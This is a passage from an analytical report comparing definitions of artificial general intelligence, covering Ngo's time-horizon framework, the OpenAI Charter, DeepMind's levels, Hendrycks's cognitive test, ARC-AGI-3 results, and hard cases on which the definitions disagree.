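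Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, but he predicted that it would master them closer together than people would expect without his framework. He also disputed the example. An AI might soon write a passable summary, but beating the one a median expert could write in a month would take significantly longer, because the expert would also explore a rich web of concepts in the book. This is a good point about "beats", since a task can look easy for AI just because people would accept a result much worse than an expert's.

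Later evidence supports Byrnes on the general point. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a paper that reanalyzes their results, gives simple spatial reasoning as an example of a task that is quick for people but hard for AI, and notes that AI can also quickly do some tasks that would take people extremely long. Human time still predicts a good deal on average, since the models' success rates in the METR study fell fairly steadily as tasks got longer. But an employer can't use it to predict whether a system will manage any particular one-day task.

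### A standard that most people fail

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to demanding definitions of AGI in general. It argues that a definition should include at least the average human, because people are the standard example of general intelligence. It mainly criticizes the requirement that AGI do anything that any human can do, which sounds like the ordinary human level but requires the abilities of Einstein. People can then call AGI a human-level milestone and also call it very distant, because current AI is nowhere near a level that almost no human reaches.

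The post proposes several terms instead. A "baby AGI" solves new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. According to the post, such systems already existed in July 2025. A "weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack other abilities, such as long-term memory. A "strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer. A system that could do anything the smartest humans can do would already be a form of superintelligence.

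Ngo's definition is less demanding than the one the post mainly criticizes, but the objection still applies to its upper levels, since no single person beats most specialists in most fields. It barely applies at the one-second level, because almost everyone is an expert at recognizing objects or judging sentences in their own language.

One commenter took the opposite view, that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans. The commenter argued that most humans can't do the interesting things humanity does, and that people had for years used "AGI" for a machine capable enough to be dangerous. The post's author replied that the best-known warnings are about superintelligence. The two disagree mainly about whether "AGI" should refer to generality or to the power to change the world, and the expert standard suits the second use better.

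Another commenter suggested a compromise, in which AGI must do every computer task as well as a median human with one month of training. This avoids Ngo's problem with laypeople, since everyone in the comparison group has practiced the task, but it doesn't require the skill of a career professional. The author found it sensible, as long as the AI could also get the training a person would need.

### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

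Ngo also listed things he thought neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025. He guessed most would take about two years, but set the deadline at two years and nine months because other people might judge the results more strictly.

He predicted that AI would do better than most peer reviewers, the researchers who assess papers before publication. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference held in January 2026. Authors, reviewers and organizers who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews to human ones for their technical accuracy and research suggestions, among other things. They also found that the AI misread some equations and tables, had trouble telling important problems from minor ones, and wrote reviews that were too long.

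That is strong evidence for Ngo's prediction, but it may not settle the question. On the prediction market *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, traders discussed two tests that Ngo had suggested. In one, senior organizers would rate anonymous reviews by helpfulness. In the other, people would try to find a big known flaw in a paper with the help of either AI or human reviews. The conference survey resembles the helpfulness test. One trader argued that finding flaws matters more, because much of the value of peer review comes from a few papers with serious errors. A reviewer that does well on most papers could still be of little use if it misses those errors.

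Ngo also expected AI to design, program and distribute whole apps on its own, except the most complex ones. This was at least close to true. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. But Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, and coding is only part of what Ngo predicted.

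Ngo's boldest prediction was that AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. It almost certainly failed, because a single exception would refute it. In July 2025 the LessWrong post about AGI definitions conceded that even the best systems could not yet cite references reliably. Other predictions are hard to score. Whether AI could write award-winning short stories or publishable books depends on judges and publishers, and testing his claim that AI would write better business plans than any individual human requires a trial that compares the two.

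He was mostly right about what AI would *not* do by then. He expected the best humans to remain better at writing novels, pursuing a plan over several days, making scientific breakthroughs and doing typical manual labor, although he thought neural networks would have proved at least one new theorem. Amodei's essay, published just after the deadline, described AI as only beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. The human lead in mathematics soon shrank, and by the summer of 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI was proving dozens of esoteric theorems.

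Ngo did better with "most" than with "any", and his misses were too optimistic about AI. Other forecasters made the same mistake over much shorter periods. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it collected for that year overestimated progress, partly because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make such forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported that forecasters in one survey expected the top score on a test of real software repairs to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent.

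### Steady or accelerating growth in t

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, asked Ngo how long it would take before AI could act coherently over several days. Ngo gave what he called a very haphazard estimate of six to seven years. He assumed that AI was at one second in 2023, that a day is about 10,000 seconds, and that t grows tenfold every year and a half, so AI would need four tenfold steps, or six years, to reach a day. He said he could be persuaded to double or halve the pace.

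Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He compared the two views year by year, in seconds.

| Year | Ngo's pace, as Kokotajlo estimated it | Kokotajlo's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | No limit |
| 2030 | 50,000 | |

Kokotajlo expected less need for expensive training on long tasks than several other researchers did, for two reasons. He thought that a system that was very good at all 2,000-second tasks, about half an hour each, would need only a little more training to manage much longer ones. He also thought that such a system could do a large part of AI research, which would speed up the next improvement, and so on. He regretted that his forecast and theirs would not differ much until it was "pretty much too late".

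METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete allow a rough check. Ngo's pace means doubling about every 165 days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with signs of faster growth since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) put it at around 135 days in 2025, down from about 185. In early 2026, the Planned Obsolescence blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reported that its author's January software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Growth has sped up, as Kokotajlo expected, and he later wrote that his comment was "holding up pretty well". But a year or two of faster growth does not show that growth will keep accelerating or that automated research caused the change.

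The measured levels are less helpful. In early 2025 the best model in the METR study had an even chance of completing software tasks that take people 110 minutes, or 6,600 seconds, which is far above both forecasts for 2025. But Kokotajlo's numbers were for systems that can do pretty much *all* relevant intellectual tasks of a given length, which is a much higher standard than being good at programming.

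### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, set a higher standard than Ngo in most respects. He dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which he expects to resemble today's language models in form. It must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything available to a remote worker, including video, a keyboard and the internet, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

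Amodei also specified the number of copies and their speed, which Ngo left out. The computers that trained the model must be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can do unrelated jobs or work together. He summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2026 he repeated the definition word for word and asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) described this as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which is much weaker, since a system could store that knowledge without being able to use it.

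A one-year AGI could easily fail Amodei's standard for powerful AI. It might beat most experts but lose to the best ones, or cost so much to run that only a few copies could work at once. A model could also meet Amodei's standard without being a one-year AGI, because he only requires it to do tasks that take weeks at most. It might do excellent work for three weeks and then lose track of its project.

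Powerful AI is also harder to test. There is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, and being "smarter" than a laureate doesn't necessarily mean doing any particular task better. Amodei gives some concrete examples, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, but doesn't say how many a system would have to manage. Anthropic has used a slightly easier version, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, which only requires *matching* Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Under that version, the company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

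## Definitions by human percentile, cognitive profile and learning ability

The OpenAI Charter and Ngo both define AGI by whether a machine beats people at tasks. Other researchers also compare machines with humans, but they rank a machine among skilled adults, check whether it has the mental abilities of one educated adult, or measure how efficiently it learns something new.

### A grid instead of a line

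Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) loosely describes AGI as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks", then replaces that single threshold with a grid of performance and generality. Performance compares the system with people on a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard, and is classed as either narrow or general.

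| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowd workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT (2023) |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
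| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question, so a machine that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, which should include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional. A system that has shown it can do the tasks qualifies even if nobody has deployed it.

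Excelling at a few tasks doesn't raise a system's overall rating. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most tasks, such as mathematics, so they rated the systems "Emerging AGI". The paper's September 2025 revision kept that rating.

Autonomy has its own scale, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is a fully autonomous agent. At levels 1 to 4, the AI is respectively a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work while a person guides it. More capable systems make higher levels possible, but people can choose a lower one. In the earlier example of an AI that prescribes drugs better than doctors do but needs a doctor's signature, the law limits the AI's autonomy without changing its performance rating.

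The comparison group is harder to keep fixed than the grid suggests. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But Expert is supposed to mean the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults, and most people are not skilled at drawing. DALL-E 2 might rank much lower among professional illustrators.

According to Lassiter and Bent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the framework treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Suppose the framework's pass mark for Competent AGI is 90 tasks out of 100. A system competent at 85 tasks and one competent at five would both be Emerging AGI under the framework, provided they did at least as well as an unskilled person on the rest.

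Morris and colleagues partly answer this by recommending that developers publish the mixture of levels a system reaches, which would distinguish the two systems. But they leave open which tasks belong on the list and how many a system must pass. They write "most" when they define the levels, but later say they expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100. Aguilera Briones adds that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or tests, and that the choice of tests remains tied to the company that wrote the framework. Morris and colleagues left the tests for later partly because they wanted other organizations and disciplines to help design them.

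### The Charter and Ngo on the grid

Morris and colleagues match the OpenAI Charter's definition to Exceptional AGI (99th percentile) and most older definitions to Competent AGI. They don't explain why they place the Charter so high. If "humans" in the Charter means the workers in each occupation, a system that outperforms the typical worker would be only slightly above the 50th percentile and would count as Competent.

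The Charter's requirement of high autonomy may explain the difference, since in the paper's table fully autonomous agents become likely only with Exceptional AGI. If so, the placement makes the performance rating depend partly on autonomy, though the framework was supposed to keep the two separate.

The placement of Ngo's definition depends on how narrowly "expert" is defined. If the experts at each task are the best performers among adults who have the skill, a system that beats just over half of the experts also beats all the other skilled adults. Its percentile among skilled adults is therefore about 100 minus half the percentage who are experts.

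| Share of skilled adults who count as experts | Percentile the system needs | Level on DeepMind's grid |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50th | Competent |
| The best 50 percent | 75th | Competent |
| The best 20 percent | 90th | Expert |
| The best 2 percent | 99th | Exceptional |

The grid has no equivalent of Ngo's time limit, so a system that matches experts only on one-hour tasks could get the same rating as one that matches them on year-long projects if the list contained few long tasks.

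### Legg's minimum and Hassabis's maximum

Shane Legg, who helped write the DeepMind framework, now distinguishes "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a system is minimal AGI if it can do "the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform". Full AGI must match everything human minds can do, including rare achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.

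Minimal AGI is a lower standard than either of the report's main definitions. Most people never audit a company or design a bridge, so a system could fail at both and still qualify. Such a system would probably not meet the Charter definition, because much paid work requires training that most people don't have.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, defines AGI in a way closer to Legg's full version. In February 2026 he described it as a system that can deploy "the full range of cognitive abilities that humans possess", as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported. He added, "And I mean all," according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. Hassabis proposes an "Einstein test", in which developers train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. In an earlier interview, quoted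 in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he asked whether a system that plays the board game Go at champion level could have invented Go.

The Einstein test is useful because we know the right answer but the machine can't have read it. The test would be hard to run properly, since a single modern commentary in the training data could reveal part of the theory. The developers would also have far less text to train on than they use today. And success would demonstrate one exceptional ability, not the full range that Hassabis requires.

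The test also excludes almost every human, including almost every physicist of 1911. Hassabis could reply that he is comparing machines with the best that human minds have achieved, and that no individual has to meet the standard alone. He also says that solving an existing conjecture isn't enough, because AGI should come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, one of its internal models generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof was still open to independent scrutiny when the society published its comparison in September. Even if the proof holds, it would fall short of Hassabis's standard because humans posed the problem.

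### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The most striking result of its test, which is based on human psychology, is that today's AI has poor memory. Hassabis makes the same complaint, saying that today's AI has a "goldfish brain".

To make their definition of AGI testable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory draws on more than a century of research into which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains, each worth 10 percent of the total score, and a system is AGI if it scores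 100 percent.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information briefly | 2 | 4 |
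| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, which includes remembering the gist of a story and applying a user's corrections consistently over time. In August 2026, the project's website still gave scores for only these two models.

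Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on one person's abilities. They don't require the combined knowledge of all educated people, and they leave out specialized know-how that employers pay for. They call this "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system could therefore score 100 percent and still be unable to do an accountant's job, which would count against it under both the Charter and Ngo's definition. Conversely, a system that can't store new memories might still beat specialists at thousands of short tasks.

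A machine's score on a test designed for people may not mean the same thing as a person's score. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that human IQ scores often predict academic and career success, but that AI abilities "aren't bundled in the same way". A person who does well on a few mental tests will probably do well on others. If the same isn't true of machines, their scores on a few tests are weak evidence of abilities those tests don't measure.

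In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed the published scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. On four benchmarks, a single common factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among models released after September 2024, when developers began to specialize in reasoning. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 percent.

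These figures are tentative because they cover only eight models in the first period and four in the second. Progress also explains part of the common factor, since newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. But if the decline is real, testers need more tests to judge a model now than they did in 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, although their approach still assumes that psychologists have identified the right abilities.

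### What an average hides

Suppose one system scores 90 percent in every domain, and another scores 100 percent in nine domains and zero in memory storage. Both total 90 percent, but the first is slightly worse than an educated adult at everything, while the second can't remember a customer it dealt with the day before.

A system with a zero in any domain can't reach the 100 percent threshold, which requires full marks in every domain, and even superhuman mathematics earns only 10 points. The average can mislead when people read lower scores as the distance left to AGI, or relax the threshold. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, made forecasts for when a model would score 95 percent or more, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI arrives in 2028"). A model could reach 95 percent with half marks for memory storage and full marks for everything else.

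Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalizes uneven abilities. Let s₁ to s₁₀ be the system's scores in the ten domains. The general formula is:

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, but as p falls, low scores count more heavily. For example, a system that scores 100 percent in nine domains and 10 percent in the tenth has an ordinary average of 91, a geometric mean (p = 0) of 79 and a harmonic mean (p = −1) of 53. A system that scores 90 percent in every domain gets 90 each time. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

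The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures in the table below are Fourati's. Fourati's plain average for GPT-5 is one point above the published total. The other results come from applying the formula.

| Scores by domain | Plain average | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent in all ten | 90 | 90 |
| 100 percent in nine, 0 in memory storage | 90 | About 38 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 24 |
| GPT-5 with 1 percent for memory storage instead of 0 | 58 | About 36 |

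The coherence score clearly separates the first two systems, but the last row shows a weakness. If a system scores zero in any domain, its geometric and harmonic means are zero regardless of its other scores. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which makes the result extremely sensitive to small changes near zero. A model that scores 1 percent on memory tests is barely different from one that scores zero, yet its coherence score is 50 percent higher.

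Fourati also argues that the coherence score agrees better with other tests than the plain average does. GPT-5's coherence score is 24 percent, and two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because the coherence score and ARC-AGI-2 measure different things. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had reached 95.8 percent by November 2026, but progress on those puzzles doesn't show whether models have learned to store memories.

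Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A model that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage gets nine points from those two domains, even though a system can learn slowly but can't build on experience without memory. Reynolds suggests basing the weights largely on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. In one illustrative version, reasoning gets 14 percent, memory storage 7 and speed 6.

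These weights don't solve the problem Reynolds describes. Applying them to the published scores raises GPT-5's total from 57 to 64 percent, because its zero for memory storage counts for less. Reynolds's suggestion to test systems again later is more useful. If a model scores 70 percent on reasoning today and 30 percent tomorrow on similar problems, the 70 percent overstated its ability.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to DeepMind's levels framework, describes ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to an AI and to a large sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage of people the AI outperforms in each faculty. Reporting the faculties separately is the simplest way to keep an average from hiding a score of zero.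 The comparison group is less skilled than the one in the 2023 framework, which ranked a system only among adults who had the relevant skill.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the people in the sample. The standard is stricter than this suggests, because well below half of people would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be, though the real number would be higher because human abilities tend to go together. No one has yet published a profile of this type for an AI, and the paper's examples are hypothetical. Good tests for attention, learning, social cognition and self-monitoring are still largely missing.

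Anyone designing such a test must also decide what counts as part of the system. If an AI can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. But people use AI models with tools and other software, so testing a model alone may not show how it performs in practice. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system and give people the same tools. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

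### Learning instead of knowing

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the system's initial knowledge, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks are from anything it had encountered before. The software around the model made a large difference in one of the best-known AI results of 2026, on a test inspired by Chollet.

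Chollet argues that a high test score shows skill rather than intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Suppose two players new to a game reach the same level, one after 50 moves and the other after 50,000. They would score the same on a performance test, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided neither started with an unfair advantage. His view of intelligence includes the learning that Byrnes said Ngo's definition leaves out.

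ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, applies the same principle to AGI. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a controlled study of 458 people.

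The human standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, the score falls with the square of the AI's inefficiency. If a human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets one-tenth squared, or 1 percent. A very low score could therefore mean either that the AI solved almost nothing or that it solved many levels very inefficiently.

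Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9 percent with another.

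The standard harness lets the model write notes for itself and choose which ones to keep. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. A higher reasoning setting didn't make up for losing the hidden reasoning. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness on its highest reasoning setting, but 96.7 percent with the second harness even with extra reasoning turned off.

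Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported criticism that the higher score depended on special software that rival developers can't use. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test with the standard harness, and Astra fell short of that expectation. But the second harness may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player doesn't have to forget every thought after each move and rely on written notes. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels.

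By November, OpenAI was no longer the only company with near-perfect results. Its GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72 percent. The ability is still far from universal, though. A DeepSeek model released in October scored 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI. When it launched the test, it said that the maximum score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and clear goals, while real problems often have neither. ARC Prize's position is consistent with its definition of AGI, although it could avoid ever recognizing AGI by responding to every success with a harder test. The definition requires a system to be able to acquire *any* skill a human can, so failing to learn one game that people can learn rules out AGI, but learning 135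 games doesn't show that the system can acquire every other skill.

The test also doesn't measure long-term memory storage, which is part of Hendrycks's definition. A player has to learn the rules during a game but doesn't have to remember them next week. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but a model could get the same result and still score zero for memory storage.

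Chollet's approach and the two main definitions can give different results. A machine trained in every existing occupation could meet the Charter definition even if it learned new skills slowly. A very fast learner with little training might fail both the Charter definition and Ngo's today, then meet them after a month of practice.

### Is "general" the right aim?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues agree with Chollet that learning is important but reject generality as a goal. They argue that people seem general only because we don't notice the things we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that easily beats him. We call Carlsen good at chess because we compare him with other humans, and Goldfeder and his colleagues think our idea of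 "general" intelligence is just as centered on humans.

For this reason, Goldfeder and colleagues call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent. Definitions that cover every possible task also fail, because no machine could meet them. The "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that no single learning method works best for every problem, and a system with limited resources can't devote much to each of infinitely many tasks.

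They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to beat humans at anything humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

Hassabis replied that they had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

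That is true, but the leading definitions of AGI don't require success on all possible problems. The tasks they cover share a lot, so learning one can help with another. Krakauer found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of benchmarks with enough data to compare, so models that did better on one tended to do better on the others. We might expect more trade-offs if specialization were as necessary as the paper suggests. However, the common factor has been weaker since late 2024, which is consistent with some specialization.

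The proposed replacement is also harder to meet than either main definition in one way, because a system must be able to learn to beat humans at *any* human task, while the Charter and Ngo require only "most". Goldfeder and colleagues leave it to others to define which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count, much as OpenAI left open what counts as "economically valuable".

They advise building the best available specialists and combining them where necessary. They think the AI that folds proteins should be different from the one that folds laundry. Enough of these specialists could together meet the Charter's definition of AGI, if a group of systems can satisfy it, though none would be general by the standards of Morris, Hendrycks or Chollet.

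## Hard cases on which the two definitions disagree

The seven cases below show that neither definition implies the other. In one, a group of specialist programs could together meet the Charter definition even if none of them met Ngo's. Each system meets every requirement of both definitions except where noted, so the verdict usually depends on a single phrase.

The cases below use fixed readings of some vague words. "Most" means more than half. For the Charter, that is work that earns more than half of all wages, including physical work. The Charter's "humans" are typical workers in each occupation. Ngo's "experts" are the best fifth of the people who do a task for a living. They get one hour per task, on tasks suited to that length, unless a case gives another time.

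### An adviser that never acts first

A program could answer legal, medical and engineering questions better than most specialists but do nothing until someone asks. For example, it could explain how to renew a contract but wouldn't warn a user that the contract was about to expire. It would be a one-hour AGI under Ngo's definition, which doesn't require autonomy and whose one-hour tasks include diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions. It would fail the Charter definition because it would not be "highly autonomous".

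As t grows, the adviser does worse under Ngo's definition too. The one-month tasks in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* include carrying out medium-term plans and supervising large projects, and nobody can do either just by answering questions. If such tasks make up more than half of the list, the adviser is not a one-month AGI.

A definition can stay close to the Charter without requiring autonomy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. They call this similar to OpenAI's framing but emphasize measurable performance rather than the independent pursuit of goals. The adviser might qualify under their definition, as long as people keep asking it the right questions.

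### Cheap workers of middling quality

Suppose a company rents out software agents and robots that need no supervision and cost a tenth of the normal wage. In every occupation, they do better work than 60 percent of workers but don't beat anyone in the top fifth. They meet the Charter definition because they "outperform humans", but fail Ngo's because they don't beat "most human experts".

The low price doesn't affect these verdicts. It would matter if the machines outperformed only 40 percent of workers. They would then be worse than the typical employee and could meet the Charter definition only if a low price can make up for lower quality.

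Whether the two definitions disagree in this case depends on the exact standard of expertise, which Ngo doubted would make much difference. If everyone who does the job for a living is an expert, machines that beat 60 percent of them beat most experts and pass both definitions.

### An expert without a body

Another hard case is a program that beats most experts at all desk work in a country where desk work earns 30 percent of wages. It is AGI under Ngo's definition, which covers only "cognitive tasks". It is not AGI under the Charter definition because it can't do most "economically valuable work".

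The same program would meet the Charter's definition in a country where desk work accounts for 60 percent of wages. OpenAI didn't say whether to count work in one country or worldwide, so the result can depend on the country.

The program could also use a camera and an earpiece to guide an untrained assistant through physical work. It might help the assistant repair a boiler better than the typical plumber would. But the assistant does part of the job, so the program hasn't done the repair autonomously.

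### An expert at a hundred times the price

Suppose a system beats most experts at every kind of work, but costs $10,000 to do a task an expert would do for $100. It meets Ngo's definition, which leaves out the cost of computing. Whether it meets the Charter definition depends on what "outperform" means. It does if only the quality of the work counts, but not if the system must also do the work at a competitive price.

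If cost counts and the price halves every year, the system will be cheaper than the expert after about seven years. It would then meet the Charter definition of AGI without getting any better at its work.

In real systems, too, cost does not always track ability. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 AI models on sequences of dependent software operations and found that models with similar accuracy differed in cost by two orders of magnitude. On the longest sequences, GPT-5.5 succeeded 3.6 percentage points more often than DeepSeek's V4 Flash and cost about 22 times as much per attempt. That accuracy gap was too small to establish which model was better, so most buyers would choose the cheaper one.

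### An expert at every step that can't finish the job

Suppose a job has 20 steps of about an hour each. A system does each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and most experts manage 94 percent. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the system has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of finishing the job without an error.

The same arithmetic gives the experts only 29 percent, but real experts finish most of their jobs because they notice and repair mistakes. A system that can't do that can beat them at every step and still do worse on the whole job, which makes it a one-hour AGI but not a 20-hour AGI. It also fails the Charter definition if "work" means whole jobs, as the words "highly autonomous" suggest.

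Small improvements in accuracy at each step would let a system complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the number of steps a task can have before the success rate drops to a chosen level s. The formula is H = ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the chance of getting a step right. For an even chance of success, a system that is 95 percent reliable at each step can manage about 13 steps. At 99 percent it can manage about 69, and at 99.9 percent about 690.

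Checking and retrying can also help. Suppose a checker looks at each step, never rejects correct work, and sends each error it catches back for one retry, which also succeeds 95 percent of the time.

| Share of errors the checker catches | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| Four-fifths | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

These results may not hold if the checker misses the same errors as the worker, which is especially likely when both are copies of one model, or if retries are less reliable than first attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's edits to software eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. If retries in the example worked 57 percent of the time, catching four-fifths of the errors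 would raise success over the whole job to about 58 percent, not 79.

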